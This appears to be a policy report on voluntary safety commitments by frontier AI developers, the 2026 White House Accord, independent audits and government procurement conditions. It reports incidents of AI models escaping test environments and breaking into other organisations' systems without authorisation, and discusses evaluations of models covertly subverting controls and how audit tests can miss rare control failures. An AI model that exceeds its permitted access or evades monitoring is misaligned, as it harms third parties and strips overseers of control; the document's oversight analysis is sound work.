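# Voluntary Safety Commitments by Frontier AI Developers, Backed by Independent Audits and Government Purchasing Conditions

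## What the three parts are and how they are meant to work together

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Khan (2026) puts the number at roughly five laboratories in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, so a company that stops improving its models eventually no longer counts as a frontier developer.

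A government that wanted firm control over frontier AI models could require companies to get a license before releasing one. A licensing agency would write the requirement, check whether the company meets it, and withhold permission if it does not. The United States has no such agency. Companies, researchers and officials have instead been assembling, piece by piece, a system that gives these three jobs to different parties. The company writes the requirement as a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no statute required it to make. An outside auditor checks whether the company kept the promise. A government department cannot forbid the release, but it can refuse to buy from a company that fails to meet a procurement condition, which is a requirement for winning or keeping a public contract. This mixture of company rules, private checking and state pressure is a hybrid regime.

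Asking for promises is partly a political preference. On 29 September 2026, the White House announced its Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with six companies on internal controls and outside audits. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president that day praised working with AI companies over regulating them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that President Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interpreted the result as meaning that the country would stick to self-regulation.

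The other part of the case for voluntary promises is the government's lack of capacity. Khan points out that an agency needs access to a frontier model, up-to-date methods and the kind of staff developers employ to test it, and that the government currently has none of these. Binding rules also change slowly, because US administrative law requires public notice, comment and a reasoned basis for each revision. Brundage and colleagues judge that frontier AI is already outpacing the rules around it. This argument supports building a competent agency at least as well as it supports doing without one.

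Before signing the Accord in September, OpenAI and Anthropic had each proposed much stronger measures. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the June proposal that Khan analyzes, OpenAI wrote that the world needs more than voluntary commitments. It asked for a mandatory government test before release, though the tester could not block the release. Eight days later Anthropic proposed what Khan describes as a regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, under which the government could stop or reverse a release.

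### Evaluation, attestation and audit

Take one promise as an example: before it releases a model, a company will test whether the model can carry out cyber-attacks. The worry behind it is concrete. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Mascellino notes that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed testing incidents too. (Since those incidents happened during tests, even this simple promise needs a further clause on where the test may run.)

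Suppose that in March the company gives its model ten break-in tasks on a closed network, and the model completes three. This is an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The head of security then signs a statement that the company ran the test before release. This is an attestation, and it is only as reliable as the person who signs it. In June an outside firm goes through the logs, finds that the company tested an earlier version than the one it released, and reports that the company did not do what it had promised. This is an audit, in which an outside party checks a company's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion.

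Brundage and colleagues define the terms slightly differently. They use "evaluation" for any measurement of a model or of the organisation that runs it, and "verification" for confirming one specific claim; an audit in their sense does both, with deep access to non-public information. The difference matters mainly when someone has to decide what a company is obliged to do. According to Mascellino's summary, the Accord calls for an independent external "auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the company's controls work. A firm that only tests the finished model by attacking it could claim to fill that role, though it might never see a log or a release decision. In December the White House described the same job as monitoring model safety, which doesn't settle whether such a firm would qualify.

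It also matters who does the checking. A company that checks itself (a first-party check) has the fullest view but also the strongest reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues mention internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. A second-party check comes from a customer. For example, a ministry about to buy the model can run its own break-in tasks, but it usually sees only the finished product and whatever the seller hands over. A third-party check comes from someone independent of both, who may lack access and is usually hired and paid by the company.

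Khan uses "second-party" for any testing by the government. She considers it a serious rival to private auditing because, with only about five laboratories to cover, officials might start sooner than a new auditing profession could and stay independent more easily. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does a version of this, testing frontier models before release by agreement with the developers. But CAISI does not buy models for the government, so the officials who know how a model performed are not the ones who sign the contract.

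### One promise followed through the chain

The company publishes its promise to test for cyber-attack capability. The promise must specify which models it covers, what tests the company will run, whether a preview for selected customers counts as release, and what the company will do if a model proves to be good at cyber-attacks, because the auditor will use these details as criteria. The company runs the evaluation and keeps its records. The auditor compares the records, the release date and the minutes of the release decision with the published text, and reports whether the company kept its promise. If the auditor finds a fault, the company corrects it, a step known as remediation. A government purchasing office then reads the auditor's conclusion, because its contract requires a satisfactory report or remediation by a fixed date. A company that provides neither loses the sale, which gives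 it a reason to test the right model in the first place.

Without the audit, a buyer has only the company's word that it will keep its promise, though it may well do so. The buyer cannot distinguish a developer that spent six weeks on hard break-in tasks from one that ran an easy set the night before launch, since both can publish the same statement. Brundage and colleagues expect this to lead to adverse selection, because a careful developer bears the cost of its care while a less cautious one makes similar claims for less.

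An audit can also take place without definite standards to audit against. If a company promised only to take cyber risk seriously before release, an auditor could confirm little more than that meetings took place. The Accord is exposed to this problem because it neither establishes a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes, and it leaves the companies to work out standards in regular meetings. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 but to have minimum standards for internal controls in place only by 31 January 2027, so the auditor may arrive a month before the standards. That could be harmless, as auditors need time to settle in, but an auditor who spends the month helping to write the standards will later be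 judging partly their own work.

A criterion can be precise and still set a low standard. Khan notes that the annual audit in OpenAI's proposal would test whether a laboratory complies with its own framework. A laboratory that promised to try two easy attack tasks would therefore pass if it tried them.

If the contract contains the term but nobody verifies compliance, the government has to rely on the company to report its own violations. AI contracts already rely heavily on self-reporting. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes a new clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government. The clause gives contractors 72 hours to report a material violation once they have actual knowledge of it. If a similar clause covered a pre-release cyber test, a company that never checked which version it had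 tested would have no known violation to report.

Buyers can catch some breaches without an auditor. Under the Defense Department's guidance on "unbiased" AI, described in MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, officials send the contractor written notice of a suspect output, and the contractor must answer within 15 business days. That can work because users see a slanted answer on their screens. They can't tell from the product that a developer skipped a cyber test, so a safety condition needs an auditor far more than a condition about outputs does.

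The remaining gap is that an audit can find a fault and nothing changes. Khan separates a "detection layer" of audits and disclosure from a "consequence layer" that decides what follows, and argues that detection without a defined consequence does not bind developers. She is writing about legal liability, but losing a contract is a similar consequence. Her claim is slightly too strong as a description of how developers behave. Brundage and colleagues cite safety issues that CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, found in pre-deployment tests and that developers addressed before release without facing a penalty. But those developers had agreed to the tests, and fixing the faults presumably did not make them miss a launch. The consequence layer is meant for companies that have a deadline and would rather not know about faults.

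Even with all three parts in place, this arrangement would restrict developers less than a licensing requirement would, because a developer that failed its audit could still release the model to everyone except the government.

### From 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July and September 2023 | President Biden brokers voluntary safety commitments with leading AI companies | Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) |
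| December 2025 | The White House budget office tells agencies to put "unbiased AI" principles into contracts for language models | MeriTalk |
| January 2026 | Researchers propose frontier AI audits and their use in public procurement | Brundage and colleagues |
| June 2026 | President Trump orders a voluntary scheme for government scrutiny of frontier models before release | Crowell & Moring |
| June 2026 | OpenAI proposes keeping unevaluated frontier models off federal systems | OpenAI |
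| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the Accord | Mascellino |
| 4 October 2026 | President Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy | Crowell & Moring |
| 19 October 2026 | The GSA clause on language models takes effect | MeriTalk |
| October 2026 | The Defense Department issues contract language on "unbiased" outputs | MeriTalk |
| 3 December 2026 | The Accord's signatories and federal officials set dates for auditors and internal standards | The Jerusalem Post |

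### Which links exist

Commitment and evaluation are linked. Developers have promised to test their models and do so, and CAISI also tests some of them. All of this depends on the developers' continued agreement.

At the federal level, the link between commitment and audit is the signatories' promise to hire auditors by a deadline that, on 4 December 2026, was still almost four weeks away. It is unclear whom they can hire, because Khan found in June that neither a pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI nor a common set of audit standards meaningfully existed. States have begun to act. According to Crowell & Moring, Illinois has an audit requirement and California has a process for validating AI auditors. The firm also reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill that was before Congress in October, includes independent third-party evaluation.

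Making public contracts depend on safety checks is only a proposal, and it comes in two versions. Brundage and colleagues want procurement rules to require audits, with the strictest requirements for systems intended for fields such as health and defence. OpenAI proposes that agencies bar frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation from government devices, and refuse products built on unevaluated models in sensitive settings. OpenAI's version requires an evaluation rather than an audit, so nobody has to examine the company's conduct. As worded, it also sets no passing mark, so a model that completed all ten break-in tasks in its evaluation might still qualify.

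Federal contracts already contain some of the necessary mechanisms. The GSA clause lets contractors use subcontractors' attestations and existing audit or certification papers to show that those subcontractors are fit to handle government data (Legal 500, *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause*, 2026). The Defense Department treats its rules on outputs as material terms of the contract, which gives it grounds to act when a vendor will not correct a violation. But the GSA clause covers government data and oversight of the system in use, and the Defense Department's terms cover truthfulness and ideological neutrality. As of 4 December 2026, no known federal contract condition requires a developer to keep the Accord or pass a safety audit.

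## Writing a commitment that can be checked

Auditors and contracting officers can hold a company to a promise only if the promise has a definite meaning. A reasonable standard is that two people who distrust each other, given the same records, should agree on whether the company kept the promise. Most promises by frontier developers since 2023 don't meet that standard, though some come closer than critics acknowledge.

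### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments at the Biden White House, and eight more companies joined them in September. They promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), encourage outsiders to report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do. The last two commitments were to prioritise research on risks to society and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that a company had broken either one.

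The red-teaming promise was more definite. It listed topics to test, including biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and a model's ability to copy itself. But it covered only models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, and gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others as examples of that frontier. "Current" could mean July 2023 or the day a model is released. If it means July 2023, the promise covers almost every serious language model released in 2026, including small and cheap ones. If it means the day of release, the promise covers only models that beat every existing one, and a company that always stays slightly behind its rivals never has to test anything. In the summer of 2023, both readings covered the same models, so the ambiguity made no difference.

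In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. The group was more international than the one in Washington and included Mistral from France, Zhipu from China and Samsung from South Korea. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, in time for the next summit in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Neither the 2023 commitments nor the Accord contains a promise as strong. However, each company sets its own thresholds, so a developer that sets them high enough will never have to stop developing or deploying a model.

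### Access for government testers

Developers can also promise access to their models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, test their major new models before and after release. CAISI renegotiated and extended the agreements in May 2026. These agreements are closer to contracts than to declarations, because one named party hands a model to another. CAISI would notice at once if a developer released a major model without handing it over, but outsiders might not, because the government announced the original agreements without publishing their texts.

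On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that created a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the review as the main part of a package that also includes a cybersecurity clearinghouse and new instructions for defending federal agencies' systems. The voluntary form looks deliberate, because the White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), places the order among measures against "onerous regulations" and costly state laws.

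Under the framework that followed from the order, a developer gives the government up to 30 days of access before release, with no minimum. A developer could hand over a model on Friday evening and release it on Monday, leaving testers one weekend, and still comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described the order as an important step (Fortune, 2026), but the lack of a minimum makes it easier to endorse. Officials discussed the framework with the leading developers at the White House in early August but have kept the finished version private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), so nobody outside the arrangement can tell what a participating company has to do.

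### The Accord's four layers

The Accord, by contrast, is public and fits on one page. President Trump posted it on Truth Social the day it was signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out that "super intelligence" in the Accord's title is the president's preferred name for AI, so the promises apply to the models that companies are training now. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. The Accord consists of four "layers of controls and audits".

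The first layer is internal controls, the procedures and technical measures a company uses to keep its models and staff within its own rules. Each company commits to monitoring its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as it intends), in training and in use, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also commits to ensuring that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A company can monitor badly without breaking its word, but the hacking commitment requires an outcome, so a single break-in shows that the company failed. This makes it the most checkable commitment in the Accord. It may also be the first that a signatory breaks, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed incidents of this kind before they signed.

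The second layer is an internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company corrects faults. The wording does not bar the engineers who built the controls from sitting on this team.

The third layer is an outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so if it designs its monitoring to catch only half of its models' attempts to leave a test environment, it passes if the monitoring catches half.

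The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors. It oversees the controls, receives the reports of the internal team and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they found. None of the four layers requires the company to show a report to the government, customers or the public.

Critics have also questioned whether the companies promised anything. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a writer who negotiated agreements at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, objects to the wording that the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the layers. The writer argues that a government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody can prove that a company did not believe something.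 The writer finds "will" only where the companies agree to meet regularly and work out standards.

This is right about the introduction, but the companies made a firmer statement elsewhere. According to the text The Western Journal quotes, they regard the controls and audits as critical whether or not the law requires them, and "each of our companies are committed to doing this". So the six did commit in words, at least morally, to all four layers. The weakness is more in what they committed to, since terms such as "robust" and "as intended" allow almost any level of effort.

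### The dates of 3 December 2026

The Accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. Sixty-five days later, their representatives met the chairs of the president's AI task force and set some. The exact verbs in the White House statement matter, and a report carried by the broadcaster CNA quotes it directly.

| Date | What the companies will do | Strength of the wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
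| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord | "Will aim" |
| No date | Have the controls fully working | None |
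| No date | Complete a first audit | None |

Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, applies "will aim" to all the measures. In the sentences that CNA quotes, the phrase applies only to the board meeting, and the companies "agreed" or "committed" to the rest. CNA's version is safer to rely on because it reproduces the statement. Faisal adds that the year-end promises include plans for handling cybersecurity and biosecurity risks, and is the source for the two missing dates in the table.

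By the end of December, a company only has to make an announcement about its controls. It could publish a two-page plan on 31 December, switch on the monitoring in 2028 and still meet every date it agreed to. The board meeting has a similar problem. Under the Accord, the committee is supposed to receive the outside auditor's reports, but by 31 January the auditor may have been in place for only a month and is not required to have delivered a report. The directors would probably have to rely on management's account when they review compliance.

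The companies have also become less specific about what the controls cover. In September they named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples. In December they referred to "critical areas", a term Faisal says nobody has defined. People tend to overstate loose wording like this when they repeat it. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, describes an auditor who will verify the safety of the models. Readers could easily take this to mean that someone will certify the models as safe, which no company has promised.

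### Seven questions to ask of any promise

The same few kinds of gaps recur in these texts, and a reader can find most of them by asking seven questions: who acts, what they do, on which models, at what threshold, by when, on what evidence, and who sees the result.

For "who acts", a promise should name a legal entity and bind its successors, because a company's structure can change. xAI signed the Accord in September, but the December statement lists its parent company, SpaceX, instead. "What they do" should be an act that an observer could see, such as running a test or publishing a document. "Empower" and "work toward" do not describe such acts. For "which models", the promise needs a rule that determines whether any given model is covered, including models that only the company's own staff use.

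A commitment needs a threshold, meaning a result that counts as failure or triggers a further step. Without one, even an alarming result breaks no promise. The deadline can be a date or a clearly defined event. The drafter should be able to name the record that would settle a dispute, and should check that somebody will keep it. Someone outside the company should also see the result, because otherwise it puts no outside pressure on the company.

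| Question | Red-teaming, July 2023 | Risk thresholds, Seoul, May 2024 | Third layer of the Accord, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who acts? | Each company, with independent experts | Each company | Each company, with an outside auditor or evaluator |
| What do they do? | Attack the model in listed areas of risk | Publish the levels at which severe risks become intolerable | Assess whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
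| On which models? | Major public releases beyond the "current" frontier | Models that match or exceed the most advanced | "Frontier models", with no test for which ones count |
| At what threshold? | None | Each company chooses | Whatever the company intended |
| By when? | Before release | February 2025 | No date for the assessment |
| On what evidence? | A public report that covers the safety tests | The published framework | Not stated |
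| Who sees the result? | The public, apart from details too dangerous to publish | The public, apart from sensitive details | The board committee |

The Seoul promise is the easiest to check. In February 2025 anyone online could look for a company's framework and see whether it contained thresholds. This could confirm that the company had published a framework, but not that its AI was safe.

The Accord's third layer is the most recent of the three texts and contains the fewest definite answers, but the table understates one advantage. The Accord's auditor examines whether the company's own safeguards work, rather than examining a model as the red-teamers did in 2023, and this is closer to what a government buyer needs to know.

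### The third layer as a checkable clause

A version of the third layer that answers all seven questions could look like this. The figures are only illustrations.

> The company, with its subsidiaries and any successor, will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The auditor will test the controls on every covered model before the company connects that model to the internet or gives anyone outside its staff access to it, and every six months after that while the model is in use. A covered model is any general-purpose model that the company trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In each test the auditor will try at least 300 times to get the model to enter a decoy system that it has no permission to use. The auditor will design these attempts itself, and the company will not know them in advance. All attempts will take place on a closed network. The controls fail if the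 model enters a decoy system even once. The auditor will have the complete logs. It will send its report to the board committee and CAISI on the same day, within 30 days of the test. The company will publish the number of attempts and failures within a further 30 days.

An auditor could apply this clause, and two auditors with the same logs should reach the same verdict. The clause doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what happens after a failed test, so both need separate rules.

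The test comes before the model first goes online because a clause that applied only from public release would not have covered the incidents at Anthropic.

An audit with a pass mark of zero failures in 300 attempts will usually miss controls that fail once in 1,000 attempts. If controls fail on a proportion *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing is (1 − *p*)^300. Controls that fail once in 100 attempts pass about 5% of the time, while those that fail once in 1,000 pass about 74% of the time. If a model with the latter controls then faced 100,000 equally difficult situations, the company should expect about 100 break-ins despite the clean audit. To catch such controls 95% of the time, the auditor would need roughly 3,000 attempts. Most everyday use is much gentler than an auditor's attack, so the real number of break-ins would probably be lower, but 300 attempts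 are too few to establish how much lower.

Nobody can do this arithmetic with the phrase "operating as intended". A precise clause can still be too weak, but a critic can calculate how weak it is and ask for a bigger number.

### What precision costs

Every number in such a clause gives a company's lawyers a reason to refuse. A developer that suspects its controls would fail one attempt in 50 knows it would almost certainly fail the test, and can avoid failing by not signing.

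The evidence on how much this matters is weak. The CFIUS writer considers the Accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments, so it should have been easier to sign. Yet it has six signatories, while the 2023 commitments had fifteen by that September and sixteen companies signed in Seoul. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign, although both companies had signed the two earlier texts. It is unlikely that they declined because the Accord was too precise.

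By law, CFIUS agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Companies accept such terms because the committee has legal authority over their transactions. The White House had no comparable power over the six companies in September. Precise terms deter companies from signing mainly when they lose nothing by refusing, so a drafter who wants precise terms needs something to withhold, such as a public contract.

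Exact terms also go out of date quickly. GPT-4 was a sensible marker for the frontier in July 2023 but is a poor one now. The threshold of 10^26 operations will also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, and dangerous models will eventually fall below it. The parties can put the numbers in an annex that they revise every six months, while keeping the duty itself fixed. It then matters who controls the annex, because companies that can change it alone could raise the computing threshold to exempt a model they are about to launch.

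Precise promises tend to shrink to what people can count, which is their most easily overlooked drawback. The clause above counts break-in attempts but omits biological and chemical threats, because a pass mark for those is much harder to write. It also counts 300 attempts without measuring their quality, so an auditor could make 300 small variations on one weak idea. A company could also train its model to avoid decoy systems in particular and learn little about how the model treats real ones. The broad promise that models will not hack covers all of this, including methods nobody has thought of yet. It therefore makes sense to keep the broad promise and add the narrow clause. The auditor tests the clause, and the company can still be held to the broad promise when a failure turns up outside the test.

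### Agreeing first and filling in later

The best defence of the Accord's vagueness is that it made a quick agreement possible. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to Hindustan Times, and the signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. If the White House had insisted in September on a set number of attempts and a pass mark, there would probably have been no signing, and so no December meeting. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. The companies that signed in Seoul in May 2024 also agreed to a general text first, and each then had nine months to write the details.

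The companies and the task force deserve credit for setting dates. Before 3 December, nobody could have said that a signatory was late. From 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor. The companies have promised only to hire an auditor, not to disclose which one, but a refusal to answer would still be news.

But the defence depends on someone filling in the text, and the additions so far are mostly dates. The text still has no threshold and no rule on evidence. The companies will write the standards themselves, so they have little reason to choose any they might fail. Government pressure on them is real but equally vague. When the task force began work in October, it told the laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).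 A company can't tell from that sentence which incidents it has to report or how soon. The day after the signing, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, had summed up the president's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which does not suggest that officials will press hard for a strict pass mark.

Drafters who leave a text vague at first can agree on a default that applies if the details are never settled. The six companies could have agreed that auditors would use criteria written by CAISI if the companies had not published minimum standards by 31 January 2027. Companies that did not want CAISI's criteria would then have a strong reason to finish their own on time. As the Accord stands, a signatory can leave the standards undefined and still say that its controls operate as intended.

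## Choosing an auditor and keeping it independent

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the Accord doesn't identify the auditors. The plausible candidates are technical evaluators, assurance firms and government institutes, and each is good at a different part of an audit.

### Who could do the work

Technical evaluators study models. METR, a nonprofit, measures what models can do on their own and whether a developer would notice a model misbehaving. Apollo Research tests whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, assesses developers' own safety tests. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes.

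Assurance firms such as Schellman and A-LIGN check whether a company has the controls it claims to have, whether its staff use them, and whether the records confirm this. Much of this work follows established schemes such as SOC 2, the accounting profession's format for reporting on how a company protects its customers' data.

The company that promised to test its model for cyber-attack capability before release, but tested the wrong version, shows why an audit may need two kinds of expertise. A technical evaluator could judge whether the ten break-in tasks were hard enough to be informative, but might miss the version mix-up. An assurance firm could find the mix-up by comparing version numbers with sign-off dates, but might not notice that the tasks were too easy. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, agrees that neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system, and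 Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia. The first combined products already exist, including one Desai describes that pairs a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. That is a much smaller task than examining how a frontier developer trains its models and uses them internally.

Government institutes such as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute don't need a developer's fees, but they answer to politicians. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials distrusted the groups best suited to reviewing frontier models. Many reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. An institute that answers to those officials may struggle to work with the most experienced people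 in the field.

### Whom the signatories have engaged

In September Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic announced its first arrangements in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) and *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises. Two of OpenAI's partners published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Most details of Anthropic's agreements come from a Reuters report on NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

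| Signatory | Evaluator | Task | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people, for four months, assess whether models try to subvert controls and whether OpenAI could detect it | Apollo Research |
| OpenAI | METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | ITPro |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks | Transluce |
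| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment | ITPro |
| Anthropic | METR | Six people assess risks with employee-like access | NDTV |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | NDTV |
| Anthropic | Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Test models, their alignment and their safeguards | Anthropic |
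| Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | None known by 4 December 2026 | | |

METR is an obvious candidate to audit Google and Meta because it has worked with both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic is also in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face, whose platform OpenAI's agents broke into in July.

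OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the Accord. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. A full audit would include such a check, and nobody has been assigned to review release decisions, so the objection is fair by that standard but less so under the Accord. The Accord's third layer covers whether controls, monitoring and detection work, and Apollo Research will examine part of that. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, would come closer to what the layer covers, but in November METR and OpenAI had agreed on it only provisionally and had not settled its scope.

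### Who selects the auditor

In every known case, the developer chose its own auditor. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, experts see this as a threat to the evaluators' independence. Developers haven't obviously abused this power so far, since they have chosen organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which a sceptic would also have picked. The danger grows in later rounds, because developers will then know which evaluators wrote the harshest reports and could avoid them.

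A developer may also have a say over which individuals audit it. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, since a careless or disloyal evaluator could leak secrets to a rival. But a company could also call a persistent critic a confidentiality risk, and outsiders couldn't judge whether that was true. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can also give each assessor different terms. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) This makes it easier for a developer to learn which assessor demands the least. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor.

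### Who pays it

In ordinary assurance work, the client pays the audit firm, and the firm hopes to keep the client. Suppose a developer pays its auditor $2 million a year and the firm expects five more years of business, worth $10 million. If an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, issuing one honestly costs the firm $3 million on average. That expected loss can affect a report even if no one offers a bribe.

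METR avoids this by accepting no compensation for its risk assessments and other evaluations of models, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Tom's Hardware reports that donors, foundations and public bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute, fund it instead. Transluce is also taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the equipment and desks. Both evaluators chose to go unpaid. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, in cash or in credits for using its models, and that some decline. OpenAI also promised there that no payment depends on the result. That rules out a bonus for a positive report, but a company can keep this promise and still not invite a critical assessor back.

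METR refuses fees but still depends on developers in some ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. METR uses both for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would also set back its other work. Access probably matters more than the tokens. METR can examine a released model without the developer's help, as it has done with several Chinese models, but it needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased one. In the calculation above, the value of being given access again would therefore replace the $10 million.

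Developers have used this position to control what evaluators publish. METR (2026) opened its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. METR has since obtained better terms from Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR may challenge those redactions in public.

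SecureBio's position is more awkward. It is on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access and needs approval to publish. NDTV reports that Anthropic would consider giving it more access and broader publication rights after the current review. Anthropic may want to see whether SecureBio does careful work first. But the company will read SecureBio's verdict on Anthropic's risk report before it decides, which gives the reviewers a reason to be lenient, even if nobody intends it.

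Anthropic acknowledged in September that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Philanthropy works for a few small teams, but donors would probably not pay indefinitely for permanent staff inside six of the richest companies in the world. If those companies paid instead, auditors would again depend financially on the companies they audit.

### What other business it has with the client

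An auditor with other business at the same company has more to lose. It may also end up judging its own work, as in Desai's example of a firm that helped design the controls it later reviews.

Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with Accenture is in tension with these criteria. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, which ties Accenture to the success of the partnership. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, and that business suffers if customers lose confidence in the models.

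Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. thezvi compares this to contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but any strict independence rule would bar Goodfire from later auditing the improvements. The same post cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is a good sign for the company's independence, but an evaluator that knows its client might pay $5 billion for it still has an unusual conflict to disclose.

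Apollo Research has a milder version of the problem. It has worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to prevent scheming, and it will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their controls. Its experience with OpenAI's systems makes it a better evaluator, and barring every organisation with such experience would leave few qualified evaluators.

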